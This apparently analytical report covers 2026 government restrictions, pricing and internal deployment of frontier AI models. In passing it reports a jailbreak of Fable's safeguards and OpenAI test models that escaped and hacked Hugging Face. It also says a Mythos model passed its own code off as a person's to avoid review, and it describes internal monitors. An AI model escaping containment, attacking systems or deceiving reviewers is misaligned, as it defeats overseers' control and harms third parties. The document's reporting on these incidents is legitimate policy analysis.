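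Two weeks of further tests supported the company's account. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have disputed the results. Commerce published no technical evidence that contradicted them. When members of the House asked Kessler to justify the order, he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but gave no details.

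Anthropic has the better case on the technical question, but Sacks's complaint about its refusal is stronger. A company that sells a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether a newly found weakness is serious, and officials who saw a demonstration had no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic more or less conceded the lack of a scale when it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

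Neither account explains the scope of the order very well. A jailbreak works equally well for American and Russian criminals, but a ban on foreigners would have left the Americans with access. It is also not clear why a weakness in Fable's safeguards would justify taking Mythos away from vetted defenders who were already allowed to work without some safeguards.

Some observers suspected that the order reflected a government grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company was fighting in court. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the policy expert Dean Ball could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic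 or an extreme form of national security policy. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic alone was to blame because it had spent months telling everyone how dangerous Mythos was.

The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence on both sides. On June 22, while Anthropic's models were off, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber and said it had expanded partnerships with organisations in countries including France, Japan and Canada. The update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). If foreign access to that level of ability was the danger, the government should have stopped both companies. But four days later, OpenAI faced a restriction too.

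### The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, together with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. It showed the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance. Officials asked it to start with a small group of customers, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 partners through the API and its coding product Codex. Ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait for all three models.

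Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners and says the company had shared their participation with the government. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each name. TechSpot (2026), relying on an account of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff, also describes case-by-case approval. If those reports are right, officials could veto individual customers, though the criteria they used were unclear.

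According to TechSpot, the concerns came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments or criminals could use the models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The limit lasted about two weeks, and Quartz (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was going ahead with a wider launch.

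The restriction on GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary, since OpenAI received a request rather than an order. But the request came while Anthropic's public model was off the market under threat of penalties, which would have made it hard to refuse. President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 asking agencies to set up a framework in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Quartz judged that the restriction went further than that framework.

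The table shows who could use each model during those weeks.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Paying customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing members | Not yet released |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Over 100 approved US organisations | About 20 approved partners |
| Early July | Paying customers worldwide from July 1 | Approved US organisations, with foreign members waiting | About 20 partners until the wider launch |

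OpenAI complied but objected to the precedent. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, including those in other countries. The argument is reasonable, though OpenAI's own vetting programme also keeps some of its best tools from some of the same people. Unlike the government's process, OpenAI's programme lets applicants read the entry requirements.

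### Access for foreign governments and testers

The European Union gained access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, and lost it within days. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, was still assessing Anthropic's statement when *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US ‘national security’ order* (2026) appeared. The EU said the shutdown underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". The Commission had announced plans in June to reduce the EU's dependence on American and Asian technology.

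Allies did not return to their earlier position when the controls ended. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the administration as keeping the most powerful models from allies and criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry of its own. Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again, so a foreign hospital or power company that builds its defences around such a model has to plan for losing it suddenly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that many allies will welcome the reversal, since models like Mythos can help defenders anywhere, but calls the administration's approach volatile.

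The gap in access between American and foreign users reappeared with the next version. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, only selected US organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. That month Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. No export control required this difference at the time.

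How much ENISA lost depends on what it wanted the model for. The older version was about as good at finding software flaws but clearly weaker at hard engineering tasks. The agency had also spent much of the summer without the model, which may have mattered more than the difference between the versions.

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving access to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.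 Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, so it is unclear whether it was following the administration's wishes, anticipating them or acting for some other reason.

Unlike a company that defends its own network, a testing body needs access to look for weaknesses in the model and its safeguards. Its findings are most useful while the developer can still change both. If the British institute had to wait until after the September launch to examine Mythos 5.1, customers would already be using the model by the time it found any problems.

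Foreign access is less clear under Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The company's verification programme seems open to foreign applicants, because reviewers consider the legal environment where an applicant is based. On paper, at least, that is an improvement on a list of US organisations. But applicants still need approval, and the top tier involves a joint review with the US government. It is unclear how many foreign organisations have Mythos 5.2, or whether ENISA or the British institute is among them.

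### Approval before release

Members of both parties questioned how Commerce had acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

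Lawmakers' proposals became stricter during the year. A bipartisan House draft in June relied on private auditors and gave no federal agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which combined audits and incident reports with an emergency power for the government. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

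Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on when the government decides. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. The bill would also create a regulator within the Commerce Department, but it had not become law by early December. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. He also favoured placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

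Requiring approval before release would reverse the order of events in June, because officials would have to decide before customers came to depend on a model. Developers would also know whose permission they needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, days before Lutnick's letter arrived. But advance approval can't deal with a jailbreak found after launch. The government reportedly approved Fable 5 and then blocked it three days after its release, so a law would also need rules for recalling a model and for ending the recall.

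The effect of a late review depends on whether a model needs approval before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools allow. Where release requires approval, a delay keeps the model from everyone. In a hypothetical case, a single team that had to review 30 models a year, at two weeks each, would have 60 weeks of work and fall further behind every year.

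A law would also have to define what counts as one release, because the case for allowing Fable depends on its safeguards, while the case for Mythos depends on the vetting of its users. A regulator that approved the model only once would have little control over who got the restricted version. A regulator that approved each access tier or customer separately would repeat what the government did in June, though perhaps with published criteria.

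The European Union already has some of these powers. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Anthropic has, must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the European market. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable (CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). The company does the assessment, so this is not government approval. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

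It is unclear whether these powers cover a model that its developer has not offered in Europe. CMS notes that the law can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output, so it might cover Mythos if an American security company used the model to scan a European client's software. Even on the broadest reading, the Commission can only limit what Europeans may use. It cannot make Anthropic give European defenders the access to Mythos they wanted in June.

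## Price, usage limits and computing power

Anyone in a supported country who can pay may use Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon without applying for approval. But free accounts don't include any of them, and a $20-a-month subscription includes, at most, a small amount of use of one.

### Who gets which model

The table shows what the main plans offered in early December 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. Work is the part of ChatGPT for long jobs, and Codex is the part for programming.

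| Monthly price | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | Sonnet and Haiku | Google chooses the model |
| $5–8 | Go: GPT-5.6 Luna | No plan at this price | Plus: Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| About $20 | Plus: GPT-6.2 in ordinary chats, Astra only in Work and Codex | Pro: Opus, with Fable at extra cost | Pro: Gemini 4 Neon |
| $100 and up | Pro: Astra in ordinary chats, Work and Codex | Max and Ultra: Fable for up to half the weekly limit | Ultra: Gemini 4 Carbon |
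| Business contracts | Astra, subject to the administrator's settings | Fable, subject to the administrator's settings | Carbon |
| API | Astra, for paying accounts | Fable, for paying accounts | Carbon, for paying accounts |

In its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI promised free users GPT-6 Luna in October, but its later help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them. Both are small, cheap models. OpenAI charges its enterprise customers 100 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-6 Luna.

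Claude's Max plan lets subscribers use up to half their weekly limit on Fable, but this allows less use than it suggests because Fable uses up the limit faster than other Claude models do. Subscribers who reach that half have to buy credits or switch to another model. Anthropic says Max and Ultra subscribers also get priority when traffic is heavy, while Pro subscribers do not.

Workers' access to these models may depend on someone else's decision. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, Astra was off by default at launch and would not turn on automatically later. Fable 5.2 was also off at first on Claude's Enterprise plans, but after a week Anthropic added it for staff who already had an earlier Fable model, unless an administrator objected. An employee of a company that pays for the best models might therefore have less access than a freelancer with a $100 subscription.

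### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it excluded free users and subscribers to its cheapest paid plan (Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*). In July, it had also excluded both groups from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship (Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model*, 2026). The Astra release did, however, change what subscribers got with the $20 Plus plan.

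Plus subscribers could use Sol in the ordinary chat window, but Astra only in Work and Codex. To chat with Astra, they had to move to a plan costing at least $100 a month, where OpenAI limited them to 50 messages a week, or 200 on the $200 plan. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that many paying customers could not find the model at first and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the rollout "messy". A spokesperson said computing capacity was one reason for the staged rollout, since Astra is a very large model.

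Plus users also got fewer messages. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that the plan covers 5 to 45 Astra messages in any five hours, depending on task size. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* gives the same range for a standard business seat, compared with 10 to 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI's estimates for the two plans are nearly identical, Plus users probably had their allowance halved as well. The amount of work they can do may have fallen by less than half, since Astra may finish in one attempt what took Sol several. But someone with demanding tasks gets about one message an hour and may also reach a weekly limit.

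Customers can also pay for speed. In late September OpenAI introduced a $500 plan, the only personal plan that includes Ultrafast, its fastest version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Ultrafast uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate. In October the company doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 plans and left Plus unchanged.

November's releases did little for people with cheaper subscriptions. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in Work and Codex, while the Pro option in ordinary chats still runs on the September model. The plan rules for Fable 5.2 are the same as for Fable 5.1, apart from some temporary extra usage after launch.

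Google launched its own top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in a similar way. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". But consumers need an Ultra subscription, which starts at $99.99 a month, and Google gave no date for cheaper plans (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

### What a long task costs

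API customers pay for each token the model reads (input) and writes (output). Output costs more, typically five times as much. At the $8 and $40 per million that Anthropic charges for both Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a long task that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 costs

2 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $24.

That is more than the price of a month of ChatGPT Plus. To use Fable for this task, a Claude Pro subscriber would have to pay in credits on top of the subscription.

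The next table shows what the same task costs on other models, without discounts. The figures for Sol, Luna and Daybreak Red (OpenAI's less restricted tier for vetted security teams) are OpenAI's enterprise rates.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Red | $12.50 | $75 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 | $50 | $30 |
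| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from December 1 | $4 | $20 | $12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 |

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI charges more for a version with fewer safeguards. At its enterprise rates, the task costs $12 on GPT-5.6 Sol, with or without Daybreak Blue approval, and $40 on Daybreak Red. A small security firm that passes OpenAI's stricter checks still has to pay more than three times as much to use Daybreak Red.

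Most customers can reduce the bill through caching. An AI agent works in steps, and at each step the model has to take in the instructions, the files and its own earlier work again. Forty steps that each take in 50,000 tokens make up the 2 million in the example, though most of that text is the same every time. The provider can keep a processed copy of the unchanged part, which saves computation, and charge less for reusing it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for these cache reads on Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, the task costs

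1.8 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $9.96.

Storing text in the cache costs slightly more than ordinary input, which might add 40 cents to the bill. The total is still less than half what it was, and $8 of it is now for output.

OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists half-price rates for work that is not urgent and double rates for faster service. A single request with more than 272,000 input tokens also costs extra.

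Prices per token can mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Franzen (2026) found in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that Carbon's launch price was lower than that of both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. But Carbon explores a problem at length and checks its own work, which takes more tokens. If it needed twice as many as Fable, its price advantage after December 1 would disappear. Conversely, OpenAI argues in *GPT-6 Astra next generation work* that Astra, an expensive model, finishes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

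### Effort settings

Two people can use the same model and get different results because one of them can afford to let it reason for longer. Developers offer an effort setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Astra has five levels in the API, from low to max. At higher levels the price per token stays the same, but the model writes more tokens. At Fable 5.2's output price, an answer that takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and text costs 20 cents, and one that takes 50,000 costs $2.

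Higher effort settings use up a subscriber's allowance sooner, and some plans exclude the top settings. In ordinary chats, a Plus subscriber can choose Medium or High, but not Extra High, which comes with the $100 plan.

ARC Prize, a foundation that sets reasoning tests for AI, published a measurement of this effect in December 2024. It ran OpenAI's o3 model on its first test, ARC-AGI-1, with two budgets.

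| Computation | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About $20, by ARC Prize's first estimate | 75.7% |
| 172 times as much | About $3,400, if cost rises in proportion | 87.5% |

The larger budget roughly halved the share of wrong answers, from 24.3% to 12.5%, an average drop of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. The model is now obsolete and the tradeoff varies by task, so the numbers should not be applied to Fable or Astra. But they show how steeply the computation needed for the last few correct answers can rise.

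Anthropic's published benchmark comparison for Fable 5.2 used each model's highest available effort unless it stated otherwise. A subscriber who keeps the effort low to save usage allowance should therefore not expect the same scores from the same model.

OpenAI warns that higher effort does not always improve the result and cannot make up for missing files or unclear instructions. It also states that Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort. A Plus subscriber with a few Astra messages might therefore do best to use them at low effort, which somewhat reduces the advantage of the expensive plans.

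### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The largest differences come from running many copies of a model at once. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 100 years for a single agent.

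At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the output from a run like this might cost a customer roughly $7.9 million. This estimate assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second throughout, an invented figure, for a total of about 158 billion tokens. Input would cost extra.

The customer would also need permission to use the model that fast. OpenAI limits how many tokens an API account can process each minute and raises the limit as the customer spends more. These agents would write 30 million tokens a minute. The top tier allows 40 million, but that includes the tokens the agents read. A new customer on the lowest paid tier gets 500,000, so the same output would take 220 days instead of 88 hours, even if the customer had the money to pay for it.

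Hardly anyone except large companies and governments could pay such a bill. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list price, only the cost of running its chips and whatever revenue it loses by not selling that capacity. It is harder to say how much of the result came from scale. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, more of the success came from a good idea and less from computing power.

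### Cheaper models catch up

The best argument that price is a minor barrier is that cheap models improve quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 as its strongest public model. By November, Opus 5.5 had outscored it on ten of the eleven general tests for which Anthropic published both models' scores. On the eleventh, a test of office projects, Opus scored higher on one measure and slightly lower on the other. Claude Pro includes Opus, so within about ten weeks $20 subscribers could use a better model than the one $100 subscribers had been rationing.

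Prices for the top models have also come down. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than they did, so the $24 task would have cost more than $60 in April. Cache reads on Fable 5.2 cost 80% less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did at its promotional price.

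Competition also helped subscribers. In July Anthropic dropped its plan to sell Fable 5 only at API prices and kept it in the Max subscription. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to GPT-5.6 Sol, and asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* gives the same explanation and reports that Sol performs similarly at a third of the cost. Pro subscribers gained much less. They got a one-time $100 credit, enough for three of the long tasks at July's prices without caching.

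This is strong evidence that a fixed level of ability soon becomes affordable, but weaker evidence about access to the strongest model at any given time, because each new class of model has tended to start at a higher price. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Astra costs two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest model's lead can also be large while it lasts. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%.

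A delay of a few months in getting the newest model probably matters little to most users. A student loses almost nothing by writing an essay with a slightly older one. The delay matters more to those whose competitors already have the newer model, such as a trading firm or a laboratory racing another to a result.

### Discounts for scientists and students

Developers give some access away. Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for scientists. Standard seats are free for a year, and premium seats, which allow five times the usage, cost $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution must apply and can then add the rest of the group. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, which would pay for about 2,000 of the $24 tasks.

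These generous terms do not always include the strongest model. On an ordinary Team plan, standard seats get Fable only through paid credits. If the scientists' plan works the same way, a free seat includes Opus but requires paid credits for Fable, and the $15 seat is the better value. Biologists and chemists get only Opus with either seat, because Fable's safeguards still apply at the discounted price.

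OpenAI offers life-science laboratories at US universities up to 30 free business seats for up to a year. Each seat includes the same 5 to 45 Astra messages every five hours that paying businesses get. The specialised biology model needs separate approval. Google gives college students a free year of its $19.99 plan, which includes Neon but not Carbon.

### Countries without the service

Customers who can afford a plan may still lack access because of where they live. Google sells its paid AI plans in more than 150 countries and territories, but offers Carbon within Google Search in only some of them. According to Google, subscribers who travel to a country where it does not sell Ultra cannot use the plan until they return.

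Companies also withhold individual products from some countries. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on Astra and keep working between conversations. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not use dots at launch, though they could use Astra in other ways for the same subscription price. People in rich countries can therefore have full access to a model but still miss some of the most useful products built on it.

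Where the services are on sale, who can afford them depends on local incomes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* describes an $8 plan with adjusted prices in some markets, but Go does not include Astra. Google lists Yemen among the countries where Ultra is available, but the cheapest plan with Carbon costs $1,200 a year, which is more than the average person's income there.

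## Models that developers use before release or never release

For the first weeks or months that a model is in use, nobody outside the company that trained it can use it at any price. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without release. Staff might have it write code, run experiments or help train the next model. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before Project Glasswing's members got it. OpenAI has built at least one model that it never meant to release.

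### The usual order of access

A developer's staff get access to a new model first, though not always all at once. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of very strong general abilities. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to review a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. It then opened an early version to staff on February 24, 2026.

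OpenAI tightened its controls for GPT-6 Astra after models it was testing in July escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes alignment tests that a version had to pass before internal use. The version then went through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's internal monitors work much like the ones for outside customers, and can page a person to stop the work.

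Governments and outside testers usually get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, some of them government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra. Testers get a model in order to examine it, so their access does little to spread its benefits.

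Selected customers get access next, and not all of them are security organisations. Before Fable 5 went on sale, the payments company Stripe used it to convert a program of 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that Stripe thought would have taken a team more than two months. The trading firm IMC tried the model on its own trading-analysis tests. Anthropic published both companies' comments at launch but did not say how long before release they got access. Early access could be worth more to a firm than any subscription, because the firm could use the model before its competitors.

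Paying users get the model next, and free users may wait much longer. In early December, three months after Astra launched, ChatGPT's free plan still did not include it.

### How long each group waited

An access lag is the time between one group's first use of a capability and another group's. The table lists the dates for some of the main 2026 models.

| Model | First known internal use | First selected customers | Paying public | Staff to selected customers | Selected customers to public |
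|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7 | No general release, but Fable 5 followed on June 9 | 42 days | 63 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Some time before June 9 | Some time before June 9 | June 9 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Some time before June 26 | June 26 | About two weeks later | Unknown | About 14 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 1 at the latest | September 3 | Over the following days | At least 33 days | Days |
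| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 1 at the latest | None known | None known | More than 90 days so far | Not applicable |

The 63 days in the first row separate the releases of two different models, Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. June 9 is therefore a fair date for when the public got that level of general ability, but not for hacking and virology, because of Fable's safeguards. The government's June order took Fable off sale within days of its release, so anyone who had not used it by then had to wait until July 1, 85 days after the Glasswing members got access to Mythos Preview.

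Astra reached paying customers much faster. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that the first users were a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and that subscribers and API developers would follow "in the coming days". The longer wait was before release, while OpenAI used the model internally. The August 1 date comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports results from an internal version of Astra. Staff had presumably been using it for some time by then, so 33 days is a minimum for that wait.

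Some earlier lags were longer. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 a research project first made the company confident that it could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI first released such a model to the public, o1-preview, more than a year later, in September 2024, although an early research result is far from a usable model.

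### The unreleased mathematics model

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" when it launched the model on September 3. Five days later, it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof from an internal model. OpenAI described that internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI had set the internal model to work on September 1, so it already had a more capable model than Astra when customers first got access to Astra.

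On October 6 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same unreleased model. They contain 372 families of results, from attempts at about 4,000 problems. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and the average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT's Pro setting.

Mathematicians elsewhere could not buy access to the model, even though they could have raised the money to use it. A university department could afford three hours of computing per result, and probably many failed attempts too. The ten results from August were even cheaper. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

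This is strong evidence that the best public models are behind the best existing ones, but weaker evidence of how far behind they are. A fair measure would need Astra's success rate on the same 4,000 problems. Mathematics may also exaggerate the gap. A computer can check many proofs, which makes it easier to train a model on them and to let it work alone, so a model with a large lead in mathematics may not have a large lead in other work, such as drafting contracts.

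OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects. It is unclear whether Astra is the mathematics model, a smaller related model or something separate. If it is the mathematics model, paying customers waited about eleven weeks for access, counting from the start of September, and if it is not, they are still waiting.

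In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge (OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026)). Anthropic has also reported mathematical results from an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

Before the October release, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing private models on hard problems, because this risks "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". It also wanted them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

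OpenAI published the papers, so everyone can build on them. But a doctoral student who has spent three years on one of the 372 results can no longer get credit for finding it first, and mathematicians outside the company had no say in which problems the model tried.

### Why an internal lead might grow

A developer's lead in mathematics ends when it releases its best model, but a lead in AI research could last longer because the developer can use that model to build a better one before the release.

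Suppose two laboratories have equal knowledge and equal numbers of chips. One has a new internal model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The other uses the best public model, which makes its research 1.2 times as fast. Over three months, the first laboratory does 4.5 months' worth of ordinary research and the second does 3.6, so the first leads by 0.9 months. The first then uses its progress to build a model that makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the second gets the first's old internal model. Over the next three months, the first does 6 months' worth of research and the second does 4.5, so the lead grows to 2.4 months.

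These figures are invented, but they show that the lead compounds only if each new model widens the difference in research speed. If the speeds stayed at 1.5 and 1.2, the lead would grow by the same 0.9 months each quarter. The lead also depends on the length of the access lag. If the first laboratory had released its model after two weeks, and the second had adopted it at once, the initial lead would have been 0.15 months, or four to five days.

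Releasing Fable does not fully close the gap between Anthropic and its rivals, because the model's restriction on AI research requests applies only to outsiders. A rival that buys Fable therefore works no faster than before on some of the research that matters most in the competition to develop AI.

The example also assumes that the second laboratory has no internal model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have one. Compounding might therefore widen the gap between those three less than the gap between them and universities, smaller companies and most governments.

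### How much AI speeds up research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expresses this effect as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a laboratory makes as much research progress in a month as it would in a month and a half without AI. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the group sharply shortened its forecasts, based mainly on its own estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

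Outside estimates of this kind are hard to check. The obvious experiment would require half a company's researchers to work without AI for several months, and no company is likely to agree to that.

Developers' own evidence is mixed. In its June report on Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. It relied partly on an index of model capability over time. If AI research were compounding, each new model should exceed the old trend by more than the last one did, but Mythos 5 exceeded it by about as much as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic also judged that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers, citing as one example that the model tried to pass its own code off as a person's to avoid a second review. The independent evaluator METR reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's.

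OpenAI's September figures suggest more acceleration. In mid-August, experiments per researcher reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, and some teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents did much of that work (Fortune (2026)). But a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed off very little high-level planning. The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress, since it can rise when the company buys more chips or when cheap agents run experiments that nobody would have bothered with before.

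Other models also played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which OpenAI said was a first for the company. In his essay, Pachocki wrote that, based on internal results, he strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development (*Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*). His view deserves some weight because he has seen those results, but outsiders have not and can't judge how well they support it.

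### Competition and computing power

Competition limits how long a company can keep a good model to itself. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. A developer that waits too long loses customers and the revenue that pays for chips.

To keep its customers, though, a company only has to sell something as good as its rivals' products. OpenAI could compete in September with Astra while it kept the stronger model for itself. If research with an internal model ever became worth more than selling access to it, competition might even encourage companies to hold models back.

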